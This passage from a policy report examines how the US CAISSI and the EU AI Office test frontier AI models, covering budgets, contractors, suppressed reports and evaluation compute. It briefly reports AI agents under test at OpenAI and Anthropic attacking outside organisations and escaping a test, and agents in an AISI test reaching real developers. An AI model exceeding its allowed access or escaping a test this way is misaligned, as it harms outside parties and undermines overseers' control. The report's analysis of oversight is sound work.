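AISI's American counterpart also has skilled testers, but fewer of them, and officials have made major decisions about AI with little regard for their findings. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

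### Skilled testers on a small budget

According to Transformer, CAISSI has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The team can also work fast. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The assessment was narrow, because its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. That benchmark came from Carnegie Mellon University and the simulated network came from AISI, so CAISSI had built neither of the main tests.

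Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026.

The loan explains why published comparisons with AISI differ. Transformer counts it and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, leaves it out and puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The two comparisons imply similar funding for AISI, at almost $90 million (six times $15 million) and about $80 million (eight times $10 million). One-eighth better reflects CAISSI's current position, because fiscal year 2026 ended in September.

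The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contracts.

CAISI has no legal authority either, and Transformer notes that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have to listen to it. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports that list flaws found by AISI don't list any found by CAISI. That could be because CAISI has fewer testers, or because the companies did not publish the findings it gave them.

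### The response to Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested how well the American government could respond to a sudden advance in AI. IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that models were close to being able to carry out large-scale cyberattacks by themselves. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

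Only some agencies could use the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release. AISI, by contrast, tested an early version that April.

IFP was arguing for a bigger CAISI budget. More money alone would not have given CISA access to the model, because Anthropic was deciding who could use it, but a larger CAISI team could have told CISA what the model could do. IFP reports that policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI, partly because the government has too few experts to give them, and that these briefings tend to be too general to answer policymakers' questions.

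### Two directors in three months

CAISI was also changing directors that April. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a change of plan about whom to appoint. On either account, the administration rejected someone who had worked at the company that made Mythos, when that experience would have been useful.

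His replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. In early May, Fall announced wider testing agreements with AI companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) took this as a sign of a new interest in safety. That month, the Commerce Department removed a description of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without giving a reason.

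Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

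A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, the instruction came amid growing concern that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISSI could still test models and share its findings within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

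NIST lists several CAISSI publications since June, including assessments of three Chinese models, so ABC News's report in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research was too broad. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling AI agents that take serious actions nobody asked for.

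CAISI kept publishing guidance and reports on Chinese models. In the July reports, American models appear only for comparison. CAISI (2026), for example, found that the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. That may well be right, but a reader who sees only the Chinese models' weaknesses will get too favourable an impression of the American ones.

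The government had a reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But AISI publishes results on American models without the dangerous details. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that AI companies and outside researchers learn from its work. By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports.

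### Left out of the decision on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the administration limited both models to American citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 altogether. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

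CAISSI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these tests had little effect on the outcome. Politico first reported a list of seven officials who took part in the discussions. Fall was not on it, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISSI also played only a marginal part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

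Elected leaders and the people they appoint should make such decisions, and the restrictions may have been sensible. But the United States had its own evidence about the model and apparently made little use of it, so better testing would probably not have improved the decision.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently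 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The move could help. Supporters told the Associated Press that it might bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had told Congress in July that CAISSI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The White House also evidently wanted models tested, since in September it asked companies to keep new ones from AISI until American officials had examined them. And AISI has benefited from its direct line to the prime minister.

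Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had warned in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. AISI's example doesn't ease this worry. AISI kept publishing while it advised the prime minister, but CAISSI's officials would answer to one of the people who stopped CAISSI's reports. The centre's budget was still $10 million in November, so the move had not brought it more money by then.

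### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

CAISI gets some of its tests through partnerships. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies training data for AI models. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, which suits an agency with little money.

The first result, in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, in areas such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognised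 that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem is useful for finding gaps in safeguards, but its accuracy scores don't measure how much a model would help a novice make a dangerous chemical. Measuring that would require a trial with people, like the one RAND ran for AISI. CAISSI is also working on methods for this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

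Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to start with. This division of work is sensible because officials are better placed to know which threats matter and Scale has more people to write questions. Fenkell also said the questions are held out, but Scale must have them, since it ran the models. To avoid depending on Scale, CAISI would need its own full copy of the test and the right to run, change and share it without Scale's help.

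Scale also has close ties to companies whose models the government wants to test. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with CAISSI, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Scale has also sold training data to other AI developers. There is no evidence that these ties influenced DualChem, but Meta would gain from seeing the questions early or from a test that suited its models. CAISSI could reduce the risk by writing some secret questions of its own and checking whether Meta's models do noticeably worse on them. A clause letting it end the agreement if its partner's ownership changes would also help.

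Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about, to provide "a true governmentwide testing capacity". Scale therefore has a commercial reason to do the first one well. The later risk for CAISI is that it relies on Scale for test after test and its own staff stop learning how to write them.

CAISI has a similar research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. It also helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models before buying them. That work may give it some influence without any new law, because a company that ignores its findings could lose government customers.

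### Proposals for more money

The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027, prepared before Mythos Preview appeared, included $27 million for CAISI. Of this, $16 million was new money for testing frontier models quickly, evaluating Chinese models and tracking progress in AI. The $27 million is close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful centre, but far below the $84 million IFP estimates for everything the administration wants the centre to do.

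| Proposal | Money for CAISSI | New powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Licensing the auditors that companies must hire |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million a year, but a House rule stops a bill like this from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate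 spending law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would solve some of the centre's problems. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The Commerce Department could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. It would also have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget and any staff shortage.

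But the bill gives the director no fixed term, so the administration could dismiss another one within days, as it did in 2026. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. These restrictions would make companies more willing to share information but could stop a regulator from acting on evidence of danger. The arrangement would expire after five years.

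The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy, which already has supercomputing links with AI companies. One argument for moving it out of Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a finding that a profitable model is unsafe.

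### Proposals for more power

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals, none of which is law, would each set up evaluations, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models.

The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18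 months to begin.

Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a model without an official decision, so evaluators would be much harder to ignore. The regulator would also need far more of them. With about 30 testers, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined, as the FAA did with MCAS when it relied on Boeing for the details.

Evaluators inside companies would see models long before release and could ask the engineers about training. They would depend less on the company than Boeing's delegated engineers did, because the government would pay them and decide their promotions. But they would still need the skill to question what they saw, and someone with the power to act on their reports. American prison monitors also worked on site, yet one prison went eight months without its full-time doctor.

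Giving the government more power would not necessarily give its testers more influence. The administration used existing export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable without relying much on CAISI's results. Under a new law, officials could still block or approve a model without relying much on test results, unless they had to publish their reasons and supporting evidence.

### How a government can silence its own testers

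In Hart and colleagues' basic model, the government wants what society wants, so it values every useful improvement its employees suggest. CAISSI's experience in 2026 shows what can happen when a government's aims differ from society's. Because the testers were its own staff, the administration could replace their director, stop their reports and make decisions without them, all without breaking any contract.

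Ignoring testers can also make them less effective. In the earlier worked example, a public employee with λ = 1 produces quality improvements worth 4√i and chooses i = 1, so the improvements are worth 4. If officials act on only a share a of the results and value the improvements accordingly, the employee chooses i = a² and society's benefit is 4a². When officials ignore three results out of four, a is 0.25 and the benefit falls from 4 to 0.25, because three-quarters of the work goes unused and the employee also puts less effort into it. Real testers care about more than their bargaining position, so the fall would probably be smaller, but good ones may leave for places where their work is used. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has lost staff, though it does not give their reasons.

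Hiring contractors to run the tests would not solve the problem, because a government can also withhold their reports or require confidentiality in their contracts. Testers who don't depend on the government for money or permission are harder to silence, but they need the companies to give them access. Congress could require the government's own testers to publish their results by a fixed date and send the dangerous details to its committees in secret. To do this in the AI Security and Innovation Act, Congress would have to make publication mandatory for the director instead of optional and limit the companies' right to refuse consent.

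## The European Union's purchased evaluations

The European Union has the legal powers that CAISSI lacks, but it buys much of the technical work required to use those powers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with stricter rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Companies have had to follow them since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

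### What the AI Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, each stronger than the last. The AI Office can demand documents from a company. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also tell the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

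The law's *Article 92 power to conduct evaluations* lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers how companies must provide access. The law firm CMS noted that the draft covered access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. AISI can get white-box access like this only if a company agrees.

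Until August, the EU also relied on companies' goodwill for access to models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Even now, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the AI Office may be evaluating one that millions of people already use.

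### Six contracts for about €9 million

The European Commission sought technical help through a tender titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9.08 million, divided into six contracts, or "lots". The estimate was €9.33 million when the Commission published the call in July 2025. The table shows how the Commission planned to divide the original €9.08 million, so the final prices may differ.

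| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.80m | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.00m | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.80m | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20m | Unclear |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Platform for testing AI agents | €1.08m | Unclear |

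The contractors for the first five lots have similar jobs. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause serious harm and set thresholds for each danger. They write new tests that are private to the Commission, adapt existing public ones, and draft a standard procedure and template for assessing risk. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques. For more complex work, the AI Office can order uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The sixth contractor supplies software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

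The lead contractors for four of the lots are hard to identify from public documents, so outsiders cannot easily check for conflicts of interest. *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), by the consultancy Technopolis Group, describes the firm's role. The work started in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice that shows companies how to comply with the Act. That experience should be useful, but it also gives Technopolis an advantage over rivals bidding for the next contract.

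The whole tender comes to about €3 million a year over three years. AISI has £66 million a year, and its contract with Rethink Priorities alone could be worth £5 million.

### The consortium for chemical and biological weapons

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the first lot. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the organisation specialises in AI safety research and red-teaming, while its partners SecureBio and SaferAI assess biological threats and model risks, respectively. The three subcontractors are GovAI, which works on how attacks might happen, Nemesys Insights, which works on CBRN threats, and Equistamp, which works on test engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

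SecureBio (2026) says its share of the work is to fit established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system and to write new ones for threats those tests don't cover. It will also compare AI models' scores with those of human experts and build software that makes the tests easier to run consistently.

Six organisations share about €600,000 a year for all this, or €100,000 each on average. At the $350,000 per employee that IFP estimated for CAISI, the full €600,000 would pay for roughly two testers. European salaries are lower, but one large uplift study, like RAND's cyber trial for AISI, could still use up much of the budget.

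### Which deliverables the Commission can check

Some of these deliverables are much easier to specify than others.

| Deliverable | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and thresholds | Whether they took place and produced a report | Whether the experts overlooked a serious danger |
| Private tests | Number of tasks, working code, human scores | Whether a high score means real danger |
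| Existing public tests | Whether known models get their published scores | Whether companies have trained models on them |
| Procedure and reporting template | Whether another tester can follow them | Whether they ask for the right evidence |
| Red-teaming and uplift studies | Hours, token budget, number of participants | Ingenuity, and effort on the hardest attacks |
| Briefings | Number and dates | What the contractor left out |
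| Testing platform | Whether it runs an agreed set of tests | How easily another firm could maintain it |

In Hart and colleagues' terms, θ is low for adapting public tests and running the platform but high for red-teaming, because a red-teaming contractor can use up its hours on familiar attacks and still deliver a full report.

SecureBio's comparisons with human experts make a private test easier to judge. If experts can't agree on the answers, some of the questions may be badly written, and if novices do well, the test is probably too easy. The Commission could also run each new test on an old model and a recent one to see whether their scores differ. Neither check would show that a model with a good score could help someone make a real weapon.

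The Commission also pays the same contractors to brief it on new dangers and to carry out extra studies on request. This gives a contractor some reason to recommend the kind of study it would like to do. The workshops raise a different problem, because deciding how much danger is acceptable is both a political and a technical choice. AI Office staff take part, but if none of them can challenge the contractor's claims about biology, the contractor will in effect set the threshold.

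Hiring a second contractor to repeat some of the work would help, but the contracts are too small to pay for much of it. Ten per cent of lot 1 is about €60,000 a year. The AI Office's own staff will have to do most of the checking, and they may be better at judging some lots than others. The Commission told Parliament in spring 2026 that most of its AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". A cybersecurity background is good preparation for supervising the cyber lot but less useful for virology. American prison monitors without medical training had the same difficulty in judging health care.

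### Who keeps the tests

The tender describes the new tests as private to the Commission, which should stop a contractor from selling them to AI companies. Ownership separately determines who may change the tests or give them to another supplier. The Commission's standard service contracts usually give the EU ownership of new work and a licence to use what the supplier already had. On those terms, the EU would own SecureBio's new tests but not the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio could keep supplying to others.

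Owning the tests won't help for long if nobody at the AI Office can update them. The tests will need replacing within a year or so, well before the contracts end. By then the Commission may depend more on the testing platform, the human scores and the contractors' knowledge of why they chose each threshold. To avoid vendor lock-in, it could have its own staff run each private test without the contractors' help before paying for the test.

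The lots on CBRN and sociotechnical risks both end around the start of 2029. Replacing several contractors at once would be awkward, especially during an investigation that relied on their tests. The last round took about six months from the call's publication to the start of work on lot 5. Extending one or two contracts by a few months would let the old and new contractors test the same models.

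A legal case could also expose the tests. A company facing a fine can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the new regulation gives it access to the file, with protection for confidential information. The company will want to see the test that counts against it. If the Commission shows it the questions, the test is no longer held out, at least from that company, but if the Commission refuses, the company can argue that it had no fair chance to defend itself. Either way, officials will need to explain and defend the test, perhaps after the people who wrote it have left for other work.

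### Few suppliers, several governments

Two of the three main members of FAR.AI's consortium had worked for another government's testing body before the EU contract. SecureBio calls the EU contract its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records that the American agreement was signed in August 2025 with a ceiling of $3 million and has had one order so far, for $331,800. SaferAI had reviewed AISI's risk methods for the British government.

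There are more suppliers than this overlap suggests. Five organisations, including the research institute Battelle and the consultancy Deloitte, won places on the American agreement for chemical and biological tests, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). DSIT recorded 18 bids for AISI's cyber and autonomy contract. The contracts database HigherGov lists a separate American order, worth up to $2.1 million, for cyber tests from a small firm, Analygence.

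But a bid doesn't prove a firm can test a frontier model well, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators very thin. Consortia can also reduce competition. Five other specialist organisations joined FAR.AI's bid instead of competing with it to lead the work. Next time, the Commission could ask for separate bids on test-writing and red-teaming, which would let smaller groups compete and give the winners a reason to find faults in each other's work.

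A government that shares a supplier with another can reuse tests the other has already paid for, but both may miss the same risks. If SecureBio's tests missed a way to misuse a model, the EU and the United States could both get reassuring results and wrongly treat them as independent confirmation. SecureBio is also based in Massachusetts, so a future US administration might pressure it, as the White House pressured the companies that shared models with AISI.

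### Non-profits and suppliers with two kinds of client

In theory, the managers of a non-profit like FAR.AI have less to gain from skimping on quality than a company's owners. But they might give the Commission's routine work to junior staff and keep their best researchers on projects they can publish. Private tests are especially unattractive to work on, since the people who write them can't show them to future employers or funders.

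A non-profit working to reduce the dangers of AI may also lean towards alarming results, which help it raise money. A commercial consultancy might prefer to avoid results that cause trouble for its client. The Commission should therefore check surprising results whether they are alarming or reassuring, and should not assume that a worrying score is more accurate.

A supplier that also works for AI companies brings useful knowledge of their newest models, but it has more to lose by criticising those companies. The members of FAR.AI's consortium receive an average of €100,000 a year each, so an AI company could easily be a more valuable client than the EU. Working without pay would not entirely solve the problem, because the supplier would still depend on the company for access, as METR does.

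EU rules require members of the AI Office's scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider, according to the European Commission, and experts appointed to run an official evaluation must meet the same criteria. It is less clear how far those criteria bind a contractor that only writes tests or gives briefings. The Commission has also been developing independence requirements for the evaluators that AI companies hire to show compliance with the code of practice. It could publish a list of its own contractors' AI company clients and keep anyone who works for one of those companies away from that company's models.

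### Staff to supervise the contractors

In spring 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. By August the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111 people if every post is filled and nobody leaves.

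Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. The AI Office now also supervises many AI products whose maker built the underlying model, so some of its new staff will check chatbots and labels on AI-generated images.

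Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in autumn 2025 that advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities narrowed the choice further. At least two people had left for AISI that year. The AI Office still attracted strong candidates, including a former Google employee and a researcher from AISI.

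Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Buying expertise avoids some of these delays. The Commission can use an American non-profit's biologists through a contract, although its own rules would stop it from employing most of them.

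The scientific panel also advises the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) set its size at 60, and its members serve as individuals, paid for the tasks they do. They can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate one. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. Most members presumably have other jobs, so they could review a contractor's biology tests but are unlikely to supervise the work week by week.

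### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first hard case could be the break-ins of summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing attacked outside organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. They had not begun by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

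The AI Act exempts research, so the Commission may lack the power to act. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already disputed the law's scope in October. OpenAI can point out that nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that a company with poor controls on its experiments may also be managing the risks of its released models badly, but it would need evidence of that link beyond an escape from a test.

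The purchased tests would help only a little with such a case. They can show what a model can do, but the Commission also needs to find out what happened in July and what the companies knew beforehand. That means reading transcripts and security logs, and noticing when some are missing. METR's investigators got most of their transcripts from OpenAI only after they reported gaps. The AI Office can legally compel a company to hand over missing records, but its staff would first have to realise those records exist.

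A decision could take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened its first investigations within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph notes that the team had more staff and years of experience in competition law. AI companies may withdraw the models involved during an investigation. The AI Office would do well to secure the transcripts and continued access to those models before it settles the argument about the research exemption.

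## Whether governments should own the computers

Testing AI models requires computers. The European Commission is buying cloud support along with its testing platform, while Britain has built public supercomputers and promised AISI a share of them. How much a government gains from owning computers depends on what it wants to run, because AI companies keep the only copies of most frontier models.

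### Four kinds of computing

Most tests of frontier models go through the developer's own service. The tester sends a question, and the model answers it from the company's data centre. The government needs only ordinary servers to run the testing software and any simulated network the model has to attack. Owning AI chips doesn't help with these tests, because the government has no copy of the model to run on them. When AISI lost early access to new models in September 2026, its claim on Britain's supercomputers could not make up for the loss.

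A government can, however, download an open-weight model and test it without the developer seeing the questions. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before the model's files were due for release on 27 July, so they presumably used a hosted version. Once the files were out, a government could keep its test questions secret from the model's Chinese developer.

Holding a large AI model in memory takes far less than a supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, has 1,362 groups of four chips, each group with about 864 gigabytes of memory, so two groups could hold the model. A government could easily rent eight such chips.

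Some tests contain material that a government can't show to any company, such as classified knowledge of biological weapons. These tests need machines with no connection to outside networks, in a building where the government decides who may enter. Ownership matters most for these tests. A cloud provider can offer a sealed facility, but the government then has to trust the provider's staff and repair crews, and a leak can't be undone.

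Even so, a government can run a closed model on an isolated machine only if the developer hands over a copy, so it also needs the developer's consent or the legal power to demand that copy. And owning the machine doesn't ensure that it is isolated. In AISI's July incident, the agents reached real software developers because the testers had given them internet access.

Researchers also train models, or retrain open-weight ones, for example to learn how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. Large training jobs need many chips with very fast connections between them. A national supercomputer suits these jobs, though some cloud providers offer similar machines. Research can usually wait a week for a free slot, unlike a test that has to finish before a model's release.

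### Longer runs and higher scores

Wherever the model runs, testing it may take more computing than a government expects. In a July 2026 briefing, AISI warned that tests that use little computing can understate what models can do, including in cyberattacks. The study behind the briefing, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though the researchers did not test every model on every benchmark. They ran each task five times under each set of conditions.

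They let most runs continue well past the usual limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. A run that succeeded after 12 million tokens would count as a failure under a 10 million token limit and a success under a 20 million token limit, so one set of long runs shows the score for any smaller budget.

About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. Progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Even 50 million tokens did not reveal the models' limits, since all ten in these tests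 were still improving when the tokens ran out.

More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of hard medical questions, scores barely rose after the first 16,000 tokens, and nearly doubling the token budget for one software benchmark added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

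In the cyber tests, the researchers also told the model whether each attempt had succeeded. This is fairly realistic, since a real hacker can usually tell. The feedback would be less realistic for academic questions, where McFadyen and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget.

The token budget could also affect comparisons between open-weight and closed models. AISI found two open-weight models about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four and five months earlier, but it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The gap may be different at 50 million.

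For closed models, these findings are a reason to spend more on testing but not to buy chips, because testers use the models through the company's service. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, running 71 cyber tasks five times each would cost about $3,550. Harder tasks cost more, since AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At the same price per token, 355 runs of a billion tokens would cost $71,000. A government should have the money to pay for these tests itself, because a company that gives testers free access can also limit it.

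### Britain's public supercomputers

Isambard-AI is the largest machine in the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for universities, businesses and government. It cost £225 million, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists 5,448 Nvidia chips and reports that the project went from concept to operation in under two years. Machines of this size usually take three to five.

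The government paid for Isambard-AI, but the university runs it. AISI's claim on it comes from DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which guarantees AISI dedicated access to public computing and lets it decide how to use its share. In the language of incomplete-contract theory, AISI has some residual control rights over a machine it doesn't own. But the guarantee doesn't specify the size of the share, and a later government could change the policy.

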